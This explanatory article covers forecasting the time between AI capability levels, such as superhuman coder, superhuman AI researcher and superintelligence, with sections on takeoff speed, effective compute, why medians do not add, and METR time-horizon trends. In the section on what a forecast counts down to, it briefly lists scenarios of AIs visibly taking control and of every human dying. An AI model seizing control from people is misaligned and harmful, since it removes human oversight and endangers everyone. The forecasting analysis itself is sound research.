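# Forecasting how long it takes to move from one AI capability level to the next

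## Levels of AI capability and the time between them

Most forecasts about artificial intelligence estimate when it will reach a single milestone. Others assume that AI has reached one level on a scale of capability and estimate how long it will take to reach the next. Governments and companies can use these estimates to judge how long they would have to adapt to one level of AI before a more capable one arrives.

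*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario AI 2027, estimates the time from a "superhuman coder" to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, much faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. It defines ASI as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. If an AI company has a superhuman coder in March 2027, the central estimate is that ASI follows about a year later, in April 2028. The forecast gives a 10% chance that ASI arrives by June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder, and at least a 10% chance that it arrives after 2100.

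The median of this forecast is April 2028, meaning the forecasters thought ASI was as likely to come before that date as after it. The other two dates are the ends of an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true answer four times out of five. This interval is very lopsided, starting ten months before the median and ending more than seventy years after it, so quoting only the "one year" leaves out most of the forecast.

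In this exercise, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the March 2027 date from their scenario and forecast only what would follow. Their result is a transition time, the calendar time between first reaching one level and first reaching the next. A timeline, by contrast, is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a level, counted from today. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, could arrive in four years or sooner. That prediction is a timeline, and one can't infer from it how long the step beyond AGI would take.

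Both kinds of forecast depend heavily on how the forecaster defines each capability level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years between milestones that sound alike. A forecast of the time between two levels depends on the definitions of both, so a problem with either definition can make it wrong.

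### Scales based on human percentiles

One way to define levels of AI capability is to compare AI systems with people. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper first posted in 2023, compares them on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. The table gives the paper's thresholds, its examples of narrow systems, and its rating of general systems as of September 2023.

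| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Human workers behind a software interface |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
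| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; a system here would be ASI |

In practice, the most general systems were not the highest performing. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was at Level 5 for its single task, while chatbots that could discuss almost anything were at Level 1. A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but they were weaker in mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging (Level 1) overall.

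They did not build a test to go with the scale or fix the share of tasks a system must pass, guessing only that it would be very high and probably short of 100%. The missing threshold matters for transition times because AI skills improve unevenly. If a few skills lag far behind, requiring 99% of tasks could put the same level years later than requiring 80%.

Percentiles also rank people without measuring how far apart they are in ability. Going from the 90th percentile to the 99th might take less research than going from the 50th to the 90th, or much more. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and they suggest that an AI able to learn new skills could especially speed up progress to the next level. Level 5 also has no upper limit, so it includes both a system slightly better than the best human at most things and one with abilities that no human has.

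OpenAI drew up a looser, five-stage scheme in 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), drawing on reporting by Bloomberg, lists the stages in order as chatbots, which hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems at a human level; agents, which act on their own conclusions; innovators, which help people invent things; and organizations, which do the work of a whole company or institution. Company leaders told staff that July that their systems were at the first stage and close to the second. The stages describe kinds of work but set no standard of quality for any of them, and Axios remarked that "human-level" problem-solving might prove as hard to define as AGI itself.

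### Scales based on the automation of AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland grade AI by how much of AI research it can automate, so each level describes both what an AI can do and how much it could help build its successor. They focus on software and assume that the computing power used for training doesn't grow, because developers can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce at scale.

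The group changed its definitions at the end of 2025, when it replaced that year's forecast with the AI Futures Model. The first level's definition changed the most, and the group added a level for general ability.

| Rung | Definition in April 2025 | Definition in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC), replaced by Automated Coder (AC) | SC: using 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 agents per human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its top coder | AC: can replace the company's whole coding staff |
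| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the best human researcher's job, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents | Can fully automate AI research, with judgment equal to that of the top human researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Stands twice as far above the best researcher as the best stands above the median | The same gap |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | No such rung | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
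| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Stands twice as far above the best professional as the best stands above the median, at every cognitive task | The same gap, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The SC definition covers implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run. Coding is part of AI research, so a SAR cannot arrive before an SC, but the two can arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland put a 15% chance on the first SC already being a SAR, which would make the transition time zero. They saw no reliable way to guess which skills would turn out to be hard.

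An AC needs less capability than an SC. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts AI as an AC once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and the project's next update keeps this test. The test does not require thirtyfold speed or the skill of the very best coder. AI should therefore become an AC before it becomes an SC, so a forecast of the time to ASI will be longer if it starts at AC than if it starts at SC, even if the forecaster's view of AI progress has not changed. Any difference between the one-year median of 2025 and a later figure for AC to ASI partly reflects this change in starting point.

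The higher levels are defined using the phrase "twice as far", which refers to distance on a logarithmic scale of skill, where equal steps are equal multiplications. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's. That gap is two doublings, so a SIAR would be four doublings above the best researcher, and its work would be worth sixteen times the best researcher's. If the best researcher's work were worth only twice the median's, the SIAR's would be worth four times the best researcher's. The SIAR level therefore depends on how unequal human researchers are, which the forecasters also have to estimate.

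The model's more concrete test for TED-AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It would not have to do all of these jobs at once, since there might not be enough computing power to run that many copies.

The group's revisions illustrate the difference between timelines and transition times. In early 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. According to AI Futures Project, their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The timelines to both levels became much shorter, but the gap between the medians for AC and TED-AI changed little.

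### AGI and ASI as broad anchors

A third approach, from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, also a Google DeepMind paper, treats intelligence as a continuum and marks only two regions on it. They define AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is the Competent AGI (Level 2) of Morris and colleagues. They expect the first such system to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only the breadth. By this account, general AI had still not reached Level 2 in 2026, so the transition from Emerging to Competent had lasted at least two and a half years.

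Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform not just any individual but large, well-coordinated groups of human experts in virtually every field. They imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, and an ASI that reliably does better in a tenth of the time or less. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of years of expert labor in a year or less. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because a large enough group with modern tools could build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a system at the level of human experts in all fields would fall somewhere between their two anchors, but they don't divide that range further.

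The phrase "AGI to ASI" therefore covers different intervals on different scales. For Morris and colleagues, it spans three levels, from Competent AGI, which matches the median skilled adult, to a system better than every human. Genewein and colleagues start at the same level and end when AI surpasses whole research fields. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its charts for TED-AI, which already equals top experts at virtually everything, so its interval begins roughly where that of Morris and colleagues ends. Two forecasters using different scales could therefore give estimates of two years and ten years without disagreeing.

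The end points are harder to rank. Beating every individual is clearly the lowest bar. One definition requires an AI to be twice as far above the best professional as the best professional is above the median. Whether that AI would also beat ten thousand coordinated experts, as another definition requires, depends on how well groups of experts combine their efforts, which neither definition specifies.

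### Takeoff and its speed

Takeoff is the older name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Its duration is one transition time or the sum of several. In a chapter on takeoff speed in his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possibilities into three classes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of that chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

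Bostrom expressed the growth of a system's intelligence as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expected effort to rise after AI reached human level, first because success would attract investment, and later because the AI would supply most of the effort itself, a point he called crossover. He also thought recalcitrance would probably fall, so he considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* objects that this argument requires either that effort far outpace difficulty even before crossover or that crossover lie close to human level, and that the case for these conditions is too qualitative to distinguish AI from any other technology that attracts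 investment.

Researchers have never used these labels consistently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two researchers at Oxford, define the speed of takeoff in much the same way as Bostrom, but call it fast when it takes months, weeks or days and slow when it takes years or decades. Bostrom would call a takeoff of six months and one of three years both moderate, while they would call the first fast and the second slow. Naming both capability levels and giving the time between them in months or years is safer than using any of these adjectives.

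### Effective compute as a measure of distance

Besides defining capability levels, a forecaster needs a measure of the distance between them. One common choice is effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Multiplying them makes sense because an algorithm that needs a third of the computation for the same result helps a developer as much as tripling the hardware.

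Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends of the past decade. Computation per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, which together roughly match the fourfold yearly growth in the computation used in the largest training runs. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying the three rates gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. They call this estimate conservative and note that the errors in the three rates compound.

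If the growth rate holds steady, a distance in effective compute converts directly into calendar time:

transition time in years = log(distance) / log(growth per year)

If two levels are a factor of 1,000 apart, the transition between them takes three years at tenfold growth a year. If spending and chips stayed constant and only algorithms kept improving, at threefold a year, it would take a little over six years. If AI took over enough of the research to raise growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take eighteen months.

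The factor of 1,000 is invented for the example, and the true distance between any two levels is much harder to estimate than the growth rate. Genewein and colleagues think nobody can yet say definitively how capability responds to effective compute. Capability may grow in proportion to effective compute, in which case steady tenfold growth would bring exponential gains in ability. Or each further gain of the same size may take a multiple of the effective compute that the last one took, in which case the same tenfold growth would bring only slow progress.

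## How a graded scale changes the form of a forecast

A forecast of a single milestone has one unknown, the date on which AI reaches it. On a graded scale there is a date for each level. Call these dates T1, T2 and T3. The transition times are the gaps between them, D1 = T2 − T1 and D2 = T3 − T2, so

T3 = T1 + D1 + D2

If forecasters knew these numbers, they could add them up. In practice they have a spread of possible values for each, some more probable than others, and spreads don't add up the way single numbers do.

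### Forecasting one level from another

Splitting a forecast into steps lets a forecaster describe what would follow an event without predicting when or whether the event will happen. The takeoff forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and gives a date for each later level.

| Level | Median date, given SC in March 2027 | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 |
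| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 |

The intervals widen from one year to more than seventy because each date carries the uncertainty of every transition before it.

Observers can check a forecast in this form one step at a time. If more than a year passed after the arrival of a superhuman coder without a SAR, the wait would fall outside the 80% interval, and anyone relying on the ASI date would have reason to push it back. A single miss would be only weak evidence against the forecast, since about one transition in ten should run past the slow end of such an interval.

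Observers can't check a forecast with no intermediate steps until its deadline. The AI company Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but said it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what would come before. The AI 2027 scenario did include intermediate predictions, so a year before its superhuman coder was due, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could estimate in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

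Steps also make a forecaster's reasoning easier to follow. The chance of reaching two levels by a deadline is the chance of reaching the lower one multiplied by the chance of reaching the higher one given the lower. Redwood Research reasoned this way about the full automation of AI research in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). It thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and that even if AI did, the further step to full automation was unlikely in the time required. If "unlikely" meant 30% in both cases, the chance of reaching both levels would be 9%.

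That product covers only one route to the higher level. Redwood Research thought that most of the ways to fully automate AI research before 2028 involved a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend, and a forecaster has to add the probability of those separately. The product gives the full probability only when the higher level includes the lower one by definition, as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) includes the skills of a superhuman coder.

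The condition in a forecast can also be a policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't show how a decision would change it. They recommend asking how different investment or diplomatic choices would change the projected dates. In the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a SAR at some point in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did slow development and no SAR appeared in 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

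Even when forecasters give only separate dates for each level, readers can work out some of the conditional chances. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a blog post written around the end of 2025, gives these probabilities for two of its tiers:

| Tier | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: better than over 90% of humans at over 90% of tasks | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| ASI: better than all humans at all tasks | 5% | 20% | 25% |

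Any system that counts as ASI here also counts as AGI, so if AGI arrives within five years, the chance that ASI also arrives within those five years is 20/30, or two in three. In 10 of every 100 futures, the world has AGI but not ASI at year five. Only 5 of every 100 futures reach ASI in the next five years, so at most half of those 10 do. The rows of the table together therefore imply that ASI will probably either follow AGI quickly or take a long time.

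### Why medians do not add

Forecasters usually report medians, but adding the medians of successive transitions can give a badly wrong total.

Suppose two transitions are independent, so knowing the length of one doesn't help predict the length of the other. Each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each is one year, because that outcome has more than half of the probability. But the two together take two years only if both are short, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. There is a 48% chance (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) that one is short and the other long, for a total of eleven years, and a 16% chance that both are long, for a total of twenty. The cumulative probability rises from 36% at two years to 84% at eleven, so the median total is eleven years.

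Averages, unlike medians, do add. Each transition takes 4.6 years on average, and the two together take 9.2.

Subtracting one median date from another can also give the wrong median time between levels. Suppose the median date for the second level is one year after the first level, and the median date for the third is 11 years after the first. Those dates are ten years apart, but the median time from the second level to the third can still be one year. Similarly, someone whose median is 2030 for AGI and 2040 for ASI may still think that ASI will most likely come soon after AGI.

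The distribution of the total also depends on whether long transitions tend to occur together. In every row of the next table, each transition still has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, so the average total stays at 9.2 years.

| Relation between the transitions | Total of 2 years | Total of 11 years | Total of 20 years | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36% | 48% | 16% | 11 years |
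| Always both short or both long | 60% | 0% | 40% | 2 years |
| Never both long | 20% | 80% | 0% | 11 years |

Real transitions probably share some causes. If AI research ran short of computing power for experiments, for example, several transitions in a row could take longer. That would move a forecast towards the middle row, where the median is short but the chance of a very long wait is high. A forecaster who treats the transitions as independent will then understate the chances of both a very fast takeoff and a very slow one.

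Newspapers have confused the median with the mode, which is the single most likely date. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, lists press reports that compared the group's old mode with its new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its mode usually comes before its median, so this comparison exaggerates how much later the forecast has become.

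### A wide start date and a narrower transition

Separating the start date from the transition time shows where a forecaster's uncertainty lies. In December 2025, Eli Lifland adjusted the output of the AI Futures Model by judgment and gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that the transition from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI) would take less than one year, and 60% that it would take less than three. The 10% and 90% dates for AC were more than half a century apart, while most of the probability for the transition time fell within three years.

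The model extends the trend in time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. Much of the spread in the start date comes from forecasters' guesses about whether each further doubling gets easier. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this assumption could move the arrival of an AC from 2028 to 2049. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, suspects that time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value.

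A government could use Lifland's transition forecast without knowing when coding will be fully automated. It could plan for a 60% chance that superintelligence follows in less than three years and a 40% chance that it takes longer. A narrower forecast isn't necessarily more reliable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, trusted it less on takeoff speeds than on timelines because researchers have paid little attention to takeoff and understand it poorly.

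### Whether an early start means a fast takeoff

This way of using the forecast assumes that the transition takes about the same time no matter when it begins. There are arguments for expecting a fast takeoff after an early start, and also for expecting a slow one.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines the starting level as AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the end level as AI that could automate all of them. It measures the distance between the levels in effective compute.

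If AGI turns out to be easy to build, it should arrive early, and the distance to it from partial automation can't be very large. Developers could also cross that distance faster, because they would still be using a small share of the world's AI chips for their largest training run and could raise effective compute quickly by using more. In Davidson's simulations, which include both effects, his main estimate of how much training AGI requires gives a median date of 2043 for full automation and a median takeoff of 2.9 years. When he lowers the median requirement by a factor of 100,000, the date moves to 2034 and the takeoff shortens to 1.7 years.

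The relation between start date and takeoff speed reverses if the difficulty of AGI is fixed and only the difficulty of partial automation varies. Suppose that training AGI takes 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. If training AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks takes 10^32, the gap is a factor of 10,000. If it takes only 10^30, the gap is a factor of a million. In the second case partial automation comes sooner and takeoff lasts longer. AGI also comes sooner, because the weaker systems have more time to help with the research. Early starts therefore go with fast takeoffs when the forecaster is unsure how hard AI is in general, but with slow takeoffs when the forecaster is unsure how early partial automation becomes possible.

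In the AI Futures Model, takeoffs that start earlier also tend to be faster. One sign of a very fast takeoff is that improvements in research taste, the skill of choosing and learning from experiments, are enough on their own to make each doubling of AI's speed-up of research take less than 0.7 times as long as the previous one. This happens in 17% of all simulations but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this link comes from the developers' assumption that if AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste.

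In the model, AI takes longer to get from AC to ASI when it reaches AC later, partly because computing power is growing more slowly by then. In two runs, AI reached AC around the start of 2040, in one because further doublings of the time horizon were harder and in the other because the present doubling time was longer. ASI followed about 4.2 years later in both, compared with 2.7 years in a run where AI reached AC earlier.

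Kokotajlo doubts that this pattern holds. On a long timeline, companies would have built up vast computing power before AI crossed the threshold. The first methods to cross it would probably waste much of that power, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement. A late takeoff could then be extremely fast. This argument depends on how much computing power is available when takeoff begins, while the model's result depends on how fast the supply is still growing, so both could be partly right.

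If takeoff does tend to be faster when an AC arrives early, people would have less time to prepare for the AC and less time between AC and ASI. A planner who combined an early AC date with an average transition time would then overestimate how much time was left before ASI.

### Transitions that take no time or never happen

A forecast of a transition time may need a separate probability that the transition takes no time at all. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They modeled the other 85% with a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail. A lognormal can produce very short times but never exactly zero, so they had to add that possibility separately. After accounting for AI's help with research, they got a median of 0.3 years and a 90th percentile of 0.95 years. Four forecasters from the firm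 FutureSearch arrived at a median of 0.55 years, with a range that also started at zero.

The closer together a forecaster sets two levels, the more likely AI is to reach both at once. *AI Capabilities Forecasts* jokes that an AI exactly as good as the best human at every task would qualify as ASI about a millisecond later. The post's AGI tier requires less than that, so AI could plausibly stay at that tier for a while.

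At the other extreme, AI might reach one level and never reach the next. The same post says this could happen if intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, which its author thinks unlikely, or if society decides to stop after seeing AGI. The post gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in the first five years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the chance for the next five years is 10/70, or about 14%, because the author would take the delay as evidence that current methods had reached their limit. For this reason, the post rejects curves that extend famous people's AGI predictions until they reach 100%.

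If a forecast gives any chance that the transition never happens, the average transition time is infinite. If that chance is above one half, there is no median date either. Some forecasters avoid this problem by leaving those cases out. The Open Philanthropy report calculates takeoff times only from simulations that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes at least a tenth of the simulations in its main analysis. Half of the remaining simulations have a takeoff of 2.9 years or less, and these make up at most 45% of all the simulations.

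### Uneven steps and uneven skills

A graded forecast can't be summarized as a speed, such as "one level a year", because the levels aren't evenly spaced and such a speed has no fixed meaning. When the AI Futures Project added TED-AI to its scale, the path from the first milestone to ASI gained a level. If AI covered this path in four years, the same progress would count as three levels on the old scale and four on the new one.

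The choice of starting level is also partly arbitrary. Davidson chose 20% of cognitive tasks because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. To avoid depending on this choice, the Open Philanthropy report also tracks how progress speeds up by counting backwards from full automation. In the median simulation, AI algorithms double in efficiency every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years when full automation is five years away, 1.2 years when two years away, and 0.2 years when one year away.

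Uneven skills cause a further problem because they can put the same system at two levels at once. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, Competent means the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th and Exceptional the 99th. An AI might perform at the 99th percentile in writing, the 95th in programming, the 90th in mathematics and the 40th in planning long projects. Its level would depend on how many of the four skills have to meet a level's standard.

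| Rule | Level now | Next level | What has to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks (three of the four) | Expert | Exceptional | Programming and mathematics, both to the 99th percentile |
| Every task | Emerging (below Competent) | Competent | Planning, to the 50th percentile |

Under the "most tasks" rule, the transition time depends on programming and mathematics, and the AI could become Exceptional without getting any better at planning. Under the "every task" rule, the time of the next transition depends only on planning, so studying the trend in mathematics would not help a forecaster predict it.

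The "every task" rule can also produce a long wait followed by a sudden jump in level. While planning stays at the 40th percentile, improvements in the other three skills don't change the AI's level, even after all three have reached the Expert standard. If a new training method then took planning straight to the 90th percentile, the AI would go from Emerging to Expert at once, and the transition time from Competent to Expert would be zero.

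Real systems have been about this uneven. Sarma and colleagues describe a test by Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten areas. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% overall but had severe weaknesses in basic areas such as long-term memory. Under an "every task" rule, a forecast for such a system would depend mostly on how soon its memory improved.

### What the forecast is counting down to

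A forecast can name an exact level and still leave unclear which event it predicts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes six events that people have in mind when they discuss AI timelines. The event might be the development of a system with certain capabilities, some effect on the physical world, or the point when humans are in practice no longer involved in AI research. It might also be a point of no return after which human decisions can't change the outcome, AIs visibly taking control, or the death of every human.

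Sarma and colleagues divide the process more simply into three stages. A capability first exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it. Later, people use it widely in products and at work. Finally, it measurably affects the economy or security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The scales in the previous section mostly measure the first stage. Morris and colleagues, for instance, rate what a system could do rather than what people get from it. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but noted that its ordinary users might get only Competent results, since few knew how to write good prompts.

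The time between two levels can therefore be short when measured by capability and long when measured by effects. Davidson generally expects this, because companies and regulators take time to adopt new systems. The exception is AI far above human level, which might remove those delays itself and have most of its effects suddenly.

A transition time can be negative if a forecaster mixes the two kinds of event. In an Open Philanthropy report, Davidson considers the time from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy to AI that could kill everyone if it wanted to. He says the more dangerous system might come first because adoption is slow. Levels are certain to arrive in order only if they measure the same kind of thing and each includes the one below it.

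### How much disagreement levels can settle

Clear levels remove disputes in which two forecasters use the same word for different things. Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. Even people who have similar training, work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, work in the same group, use the same definitions and put their own estimates into the same model. In February 2026, Kokotajlo reported medians of 2029 for the full automation of coding and about one year for the takeoff to superintelligence, while Lifland reported the early 2030s and about two years. If they had given only a date for superintelligence, readers couldn't have told whether they disagreed about when the takeoff would start, how fast it would be, or both. The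 shared levels show that they disagreed about both, but give no reason to prefer either view.

By November 2026 forecasters had more evidence, but those who shared a definition still differed. Lifland and colleagues thought a SAR was likely in 2027, mainly because METR had reported a large acceleration of AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz discussed the same report but put the chance somewhat below 50%.

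These remaining disputes are about the speed of progress, and forecasters can settle them only by measuring it. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had described how hard this was for the AC milestone. Forecasters still disagreed about the trend in time horizons, and it was unclear what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group therefore also began to estimate the distance to an AC from two other trends: how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn.

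## Extending benchmark trends to the next level

The simplest way to forecast a transition time is to extend a trend. A forecaster picks a measure of AI capability that has been rising steadily, decides what score marks the next level, and works out when the trend will reach that score. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

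### How METR measures time horizons

METR gives the same tasks to AI systems and to people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can score the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group turns the scores into a horizon. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average in which one very slow attempt counts for less. The AI then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve gives the probability p that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a human a time t:

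p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8. The two can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do 14-hour tasks with 50% reliability but only one-hour tasks with 80% reliability, as Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

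A horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than humans when they succeed. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

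### From a horizon to a transition time

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the transition time follows from the number of doublings still to go:

transition time = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours and the next level requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly one person's working year. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings.

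The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster uses. METR calculated it from three starting dates, and Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put it at about 3.5 months for 2025 alone.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.8 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 years |
| 2025 only (Redwood Research) | About 105 days | 2.0 years |
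| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.7 years |

Estimates based on a single year can change quickly. In August 2025, Redwood Research estimated that year's doubling time at around 135 days, a month longer than its later figure.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. When METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models' estimates fell and newer models' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. This would shorten the seven doublings in the example by almost eight months.

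Errors in the horizons themselves matter less, because the formula uses their logarithm. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Starting 20% lower adds a third of a doubling, or about a month at the 2025 pace. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler tested the effect of errors in METR's human times as large as the typical differences between people. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings or about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the real trend would be faster than the measured one.

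### Guessing the target

The 2,000-hour target in the example is arbitrary. Forecasters have no good way to choose a better one because nobody has yet observed an AI that could replace a company's coding staff.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three years to one year. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Dividing the target by three removes about 1.6 doublings. At his four-month doubling time, this moved his forecast for AC about six months earlier without any change in the trend.

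A forecaster also has to decide how reliable the AI must be on tasks of the target length. By Todd's figures for Opus 4.6, a 2,000-hour horizon is 7.2 doublings away at 50% reliability and 11 doublings away at 80%. At 105 days per doubling, that would take 2.1 and 3.2 years, respectively. A company planning to dismiss its engineers might want much more than 80% reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately.

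### Whether the pace will hold

METR found that steady exponential growth fit the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Many forecasters still expect the growth rate to rise. The usual reason, which Todd gives, is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its own mistakes well enough for multi-week tasks should be able to manage multi-month tasks too. One reader replied that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project that takes years.

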